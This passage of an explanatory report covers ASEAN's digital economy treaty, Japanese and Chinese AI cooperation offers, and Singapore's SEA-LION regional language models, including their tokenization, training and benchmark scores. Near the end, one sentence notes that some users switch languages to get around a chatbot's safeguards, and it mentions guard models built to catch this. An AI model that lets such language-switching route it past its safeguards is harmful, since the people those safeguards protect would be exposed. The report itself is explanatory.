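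ASEAN has its own procedure for economic disputes, in which a panel can rule on one member's complaint against another. It covers ASEAN's economic agreements unless an agreement provides otherwise. Members have hardly used it, preferring to settle their differences in private. Only governments can bring a case, so neither a citizen harmed by an AI system nor a company that wanted to move its data could use it.

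### Moving at different speeds

DEFA lets members that are ready start a project without waiting for the rest, who can join later. Gan told reporters that ASEAN would no longer have to progress at the pace of its "slowest member", according to Cepeda. The ASEAN Charter already allows some members to carry out an economic commitment before others, but only if all members agree. The governments have given that agreement in advance, at least in general terms, by putting this flexibility into the treaty.

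If Singapore and Malaysia agreed to let financial data move freely between them, the lender from the previous section could keep its Malaysian customers' records in Singapore and train a single credit-scoring model on both countries' data. If it also had a branch in Laos, it would have to handle that branch's records separately until Laos joined the agreement.

This should produce results sooner than waiting for eleven governments would, but it may also widen the gap between members. Governments will hesitate to let personal data go to members with no data protection law in force, so the members that most need investment in their digital economies could be the last to benefit. Gan acknowledged that differences in infrastructure, regulation and business readiness would make the treaty hard to carry out. Singapore's businesses were also cautious. Kok Ping Soon, head of the Singapore Business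 Federation, said that success would be measured by what companies experience "on the ground".

### When the treaty takes effect

Singapore's trade ministry says that DEFA will enter into force 180 days after signing, which is 13 May 2027. EconoTimes' *ASEAN Signs Digital Pact as Wong Urges Payment and Energy Links* (2026) reports that ASEAN has given the looser date of early 2027. Mid-May is the better date to plan for because it comes from a stated rule. The dates may differ partly because governments hope to have the first projects ready in early 2027. ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce will continue to apply until DEFA replaces it.

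It is less clear whether DEFA will bind all eleven members on that day. Some governments need their parliament's approval before a treaty applies to them, and six months is a short time to get it. The 2019 agreement took nearly three years to enter into force. The Philippine Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, did not approve RCEP until February 2023, more than two years after the signing. If DEFA works in a similar way, it could take effect in May for some members and later for others.

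### The US$2 trillion projection

Governments have promoted DEFA by claiming that it could double the region's digital economy in 2030, from US$1 trillion to US$2 trillion. The lower figure assumes that current growth trends continue, according to Newswav. The higher one assumes "full implementation" of the treaty, according to Indiplomacy, which attributes the figure to studies that the economic ministers endorsed. Members do not plan to reach full implementation by 2030. DEFA will be less than four years old by then, and members have agreed to apply parts of it at different speeds.

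Newer figures make even the lower number look optimistic. In a report that Cepeda cites, Google, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the consulting firm Bain put the digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and expect it to pass US$1 trillion only by 2035. To reach US$1 trillion by 2030, it would have to grow by about 28% a year from 2026. To reach US$2 trillion, it would have to grow by about 53% a year, three times the 17% they expect for 2026. The studies may define the digital economy differently, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

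ASEAN itself was more careful when the talks were substantially concluded. In a statement quoted by eTrade for all, it said the "real benefits" would depend on finishing the deal, signing it on time and carrying it out effectively. The governments have now finished the deal and signed it on time.

### What Japan and China offered

Three days after the signing, Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership at their summit in Manila. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that rapid advances in AI were creating new vulnerabilities and that Japan would work with ASEAN to find solutions to urgent problems, according to *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026), from EconoTimes, describes the aim similarly. Neither report mentions money, staff, a deadline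 or a first project. The joint statement the leaders adopted that day was about economic resilience.

The partnership adds to existing cooperation. In October 2025 Takaichi proposed a joint AI initiative to train people and meet other needs, as Adnkronos' *Takaichi Vows to Enhance Security, AI Cooperation with ASEAN* (2025) reported. Japan and ASEAN now have an AI Co-Creation Initiative, and Japanese officials promoted AI for particular industries and for robots at a progress meeting in October 2026. The new partnership shifts some attention from selling and using AI to protecting against it. Japan also has a national AI safety institute, founded in 2024. Access to its specialists would help the AI Safety Network more than another discussion forum would, but Japan is not known to have promised this.

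China's offer is mainly about using AI. At the China-ASEAN summit on 16 November, the two sides named 2027 their Year of AI Cooperation. According to Xinhua's *Remarks by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the 29th China-ASEAN Summit* (2026), Li promised to help make the year a success and to pursue "AI plus" cooperation, China's term for putting AI to work across the economy. He also wants to "explore the alignment" of this cooperation with DEFA. That wording commits China to discussions but doesn't make it a party to the treaty or give it a say over the rules. Shared technical standards would, however, make it easier for Chinese companies to sell AI in the region.

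The most concrete technology-related promise in Li's speech was 100 full scholarships in 2027 at the China-ASEAN Digital Academy, which Li did not reserve for AI. *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, lists summit documents on the two sides' strategic partnership, energy and forestry, but none specifically on AI. China and ASEAN have often used themed years, including the Year of Digital Economy Cooperation in 2020. A themed year gives officials a reason to organise events and announce projects, but does not oblige either side to complete any.

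China, however, can point to systems already in use. Health officials in the Chinese border city of Chongzuo and neighbouring Vietnamese provinces use a bilingual AI platform to detect disease early. In Laos and Cambodia, a company from the Chinese region of Guangxi and its local partners use satellite images, drones and ground sensors to improve tropical crop cultivation. Governments with few specialists may find working systems like these more attractive than advice on risk.

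Malaysia asked China to cooperate on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards against new risks, as well as on applications, The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported on the day of the summit. Xu Liping, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that ASEAN countries could take part in China's efforts to build international bodies for AI governance. Taking part would give them a voice in rules that affect them, but within institutions that China had designed.

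## SEA-LION, Singapore's language models for the region

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of language models that anyone can download and adapt. AI Singapore, a national research programme founded in 2017, builds the models with money from Singapore's government. ASEAN neither funds nor runs the project, but it already does some of what the 2025 guide proposed, such as sharing data in regional languages and developing regional benchmarks.

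### Why general models do worse in Khmer than in English

A language model learns from text, and little of the text on the web is in Southeast Asian languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages, reports that English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Indonesian, which has about 200 million speakers, makes up 1.1%, and Thai 0.37%. Models tended to translate a language better if it made up more of the archive, with a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. The gap in translation quality is narrowing as developers release new models.

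The way models process text adds to the problem. Software called a tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens*, pieces taken from a fixed list. Common English words usually have a token each, so "I eat rice" takes three. In Khmer, the same sentence is written without spaces, as ខ្ញុំញ៉ាំបាយ. A tokenizer with a good Khmer vocabulary could also use three tokens: ខ្ញុំ ("I"), ញ៉ាំ ("eat") and បាយ ("rice"). A tokenizer with no Khmer in its list has to split the sentence into bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and use a token for each. The sentence has 12 characters, counting vowel signs and other marks, and each character takes three bytes, so the sentence takes 36 tokens.

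Most tokenizers do better than that, but some come close to the worst case. Burkert and colleagues found that Khmer needs about 13 times as many tokens as English with tokenizers from the American company NVIDIA and the French company Mistral. With Google's, even the worst-served language needs only 3.4 times as many as English.

Extra tokens raise the price, slow the answer and reduce the amount of text a model can handle at once, according to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026), a study mainly of Bengali and Hindi. If the lender from the earlier sections paid for its chatbot by the token, an answer in Khmer could cost 13 times as much as the same answer in English. It would also take longer, because a model produces its answer one token at a time. A model with room for 128,000 tokens could hold only as much Khmer text as would take about 10,000 tokens in English.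 Speakers of the most expensive languages are often the least able to pay, according to *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023).

### From building models to adapting them

AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch and released them in late 2023. They had their own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of about 256,000 pieces of text chosen with regional languages in mind. Since the second version, AI Singapore has instead started from other developers' open models. It usually gives them *continued pre-training*, or further training on large amounts of text, with an emphasis on Southeast Asian languages.

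The table gives the main versions. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Version | Base model | Size | Languages | Training by AI Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (2023) | None | 3 and 7 billion | 11, including English and Chinese | About 980 billion tokens, from scratch |
| v2 (2024) | Meta's Llama 3 | 8 billion | English, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese | 48 billion further tokens |
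| v3 (2024) | Meta's Llama 3.1; Google's Gemma 2 | 8 billion; 9 billion | The same 11 as v1 | 200 billion further tokens |
| v4 (2025) | Google's Gemma 3; Alibaba's Qwen3 | 27 billion; 32 billion | 11 for Gemma; 7 for Qwen | About 500 billion further tokens; about 100 billion |
| v4.5 (May 2026) | Alibaba's Qwen3.6; Google's Gemma 4 | 27 billion; about 2 billion | English and 7 regional languages for Qwen | Learning from larger models |
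| v4.8 (September 2026) | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | 30 billion; 120 billion | English and at least 11 regional languages, with Filipino only in the last stage | 150 billion further tokens; 33.5 billion; then learning from a larger model |

The token counts for v4 come from Nguyen, Qorib and Ng's *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival regional model. Version 4.8 is the newest release.

Adapting an existing model costs much less than training an equally capable one from scratch. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as AI Singapore used for its first models. Singapore's language model programme has a budget of S$70 million (US$52 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained*), which also pays for a second family of models, MERaLiON. AI Singapore can spend its share on languages if it starts with a model that can already reason and write code.

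Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *SEA-LION* how they did this for v3. They tried different mixtures of text in small training runs and settled on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code. They included English partly to limit *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The further training took about six days for the Llama model and ten for the Gemma model. They then trained both on millions of sample instructions and answers.

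The 2026 versions rely more on *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. For v4.8, the SEA-LION model writes an answer, and an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters calculates which tokens it would have been most likely to produce at each point. Training then makes the SEA-LION model more likely to produce those tokens. This stage took 12 hours for the 30-billion-parameter model and 24 hours for the 120-billion-parameter one.

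The disadvantage is that each base model comes with its own tokenizer. In *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore reports that NVIDIA's tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. The newest models therefore bring back part of the problem the first ones were designed to solve. More training text can't fully make up for this, and a new tokenizer would require changes to the parts of the model that depend on it, which AI Singapore has left for future work.

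### How SEA-HELM scores a model

AI Singapore also runs SEA-HELM, the benchmark it uses to judge its models. Susanto and colleagues introduced it in *SEA-HELM* (2025). The benchmark now covers Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers help plan and build the tests. They write many of the questions from scratch because translated questions often sound unnatural and assume a foreign culture.

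The tests fall into eight categories, which include:

- **Language skill:** models answer questions about texts, translate, summarise and draw conclusions. In one test, they write sentences that apply a particular rule of grammar.
- **Cultural knowledge:** models work out how things in a local culture relate to one another. For Filipino, they also suggest what to do in everyday situations, and another AI model grades the answers against criteria for each question.
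- **Safety:** models identify prompts and responses that are unsafe or culturally inappropriate.

The safety tests measure whether a model can recognise harmful text. A model could do well on them and still write such text when a user asks for it.

SEA-HELM adjusts its scores for guessing. On a test with four options, random guesses are right 25% of the time, so SEA-HELM counts 25% as 0 and 100% as 100. A model with 70% correct answers gets (70 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.6, or 60 points out of 100. AI Singapore (2025) explained in a presentation that the final score gives each language equal weight, so Burmese counts as much as Indonesian. SEA-HELM tests each model eight times because a model's answers vary.

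### Does a regional model still have an advantage?

SEA-LION has usually beaten the models it started from. In Ng and colleagues' tests of v3, the Gemma version scored 69.35 and Google's own Gemma 2 of the same size 55.33. The Llama version scored 61.84, against 41.48 for Meta's original. AI Singapore has since changed the tests, so those scores can't be compared with the ones for v4.8, which date from September 2026:

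| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion) | SEA-LION v4.8 (30 billion) | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | SEA-LION v4.8 (120 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
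| Overall | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The larger model gained 14 points overall, but about three-fifths of that came from Burmese and Tamil. NVIDIA's original model was so weak in both that it had a lot of room to improve. The average gain in the other five languages was under 8 points. The larger model's safety scores rose in most languages but fell in Filipino and Indonesian.

AI Singapore compared v4.8 only with NVIDIA's models, not with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The results therefore show that regional training improves an open model, but not that SEA-LION is better than the chatbots most people use. It probably isn't, at least in the region's larger languages, which the leading models handle increasingly well. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, acknowledged this in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025), calling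 SEA-LION "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards".

Its clearer advantage is that organisations can run it themselves. The larger v4.5 model needs about 51 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a single data-centre chip. A bank could use it without sending customers' messages to a foreign company, and could train it further on its own documents.

But that bank would have to handle safety itself. In its notes for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and has not been tested for how well it withstands attempts to trick it. AI Singapore tells developers to do their own safety training, which is beyond many small firms. It also offers SEA-Guard, separate models that check for harmful content in regional languages. They are useful even for companies that use a different chatbot, because some users switch languages to get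 around a chatbot's safeguards.

### A Singaporean project with users elsewhere

SEA-LION gives Singapore another way to influence AI in the region, besides drafting ASEAN's guides. Singapore doesn't need the other members' consent to develop it, but they have no formal say in which languages it covers. None of the main versions lists Tetum, the most widely spoken official language of Timor-Leste. The larger v4.5 model left out Khmer and Lao, and SEA-HELM doesn't test either, although Cambodia and Laos are among the members least able to build their own models. Thian reports in *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that, according to AI Singapore's head of partnerships, Mark Pereira, AI Singapore works with local companies and governments on "offspring models" for such languages.

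An opinion article in The Manila Times (2025) called SEA-LION a significant step but argued that Southeast Asia still lacked a truly collaborative model. The criticism is fair about who runs the project, but people outside Singapore do contribute to it. Native speakers from the region supply and check data, and more than 200 teams signed up for a regional contest to build applications in 2025. SEA-LION also has competitors. Alibaba released its own regional model, SeaLLM, within days of the first SEA-LION, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025), and several countries are developing national models, including the Vietnamese and Thai cases in the 2025 guide.

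The best-known project based on SEA-LION is Sahabat-AI, a family of Indonesian models from the technology company GoTo and the telecoms company Indosat. GoTo has used it in Dira, the assistant in its payment app, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. In Thailand, migrant workers use an application built with SEA-LION to file grievances in their own languages.

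GoTo may now need SEA-LION less. In October 2026 it released a 27-billion-parameter model for Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak, built on Google's Gemma 3 (Yeo, 2026, *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*). The work took eight days and 64 NVIDIA chips. GoTo's data chief said the model got the best overall score among open models of similar size and beat GoTo's earlier 70-billion-parameter model. A company with good local data can evidently adapt a global model itself and cover languages that matter to few people outside its own country.

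How many people SEA-LION reaches is unclear. On its page, Google claims that SEA-LION has millions of users, but the company has an interest in promoting projects that use Gemma. In February 2026, a Singaporean member of parliament, He Ting Ru, asked which measures the government used to judge the S$70 million programme. In its written answer, MDDI (2026) pointed to the skills that local engineers had gained and named GoTo and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, as users. It gave no targets or user numbers.

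### How much independence it gives the region

Governments often support national language models to keep control of data and depend less on foreign AI, as The Manila Times article notes. SEA-LION helps with both. Organisations that have downloaded a model can keep using it even if its maker stops offering it. AI Singapore has also published more than 1 trillion tokens of regional text, according to its *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. Other developers can use that text with any base model. Singapore now also has a team that knows how to train and test models, which it could not have gained by paying for access to a chatbot.

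Yet AI Singapore depends on foreign companies for much more than the base model. Version 4.8 uses an NVIDIA tokenizer, an NVIDIA teacher model and NVIDIA chips. For version 3, Google and Alibaba models generated about 5 million of the sample instructions and answers in regional languages. Mistakes or political slant in those models could carry over into SEA-LION, and AI Singapore could miss some of them.

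AI Singapore has continued to build SEA-LION on American models since adopting Qwen, a Chinese one. In July 2026 the technology newspaper Digitimes presented the move from Llama to Qwen as part of the competition between American and Chinese companies in Singapore (Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*). But AI Singapore released v4.5 in both a Qwen and a Gemma version, and two months after the article it released v4.8 on an American base. It has also adapted Apertus, a model from Swiss public universities. This resembles ASEAN's habit of working with all the major powers at once.

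Pereira responds to the question of dependence by saying that Singapore has no need to reinvent the wheel. He describes SEA-LION as a regional layer that can sit on several global models, and told Thian that AI Singapore planned to add more. Adapting existing models is a sensible use of a small budget, and using several protects the project if one supplier raises its prices or changes its licence. It would help much less if all the leading developers stopped releasing open models. AI Singapore could go on adapting the ones it already had, but they would gradually fall behind. Apertus offers some protection, since a public institution may have different reasons for keeping a model open, but AI Singapore's version has only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than its largest model.
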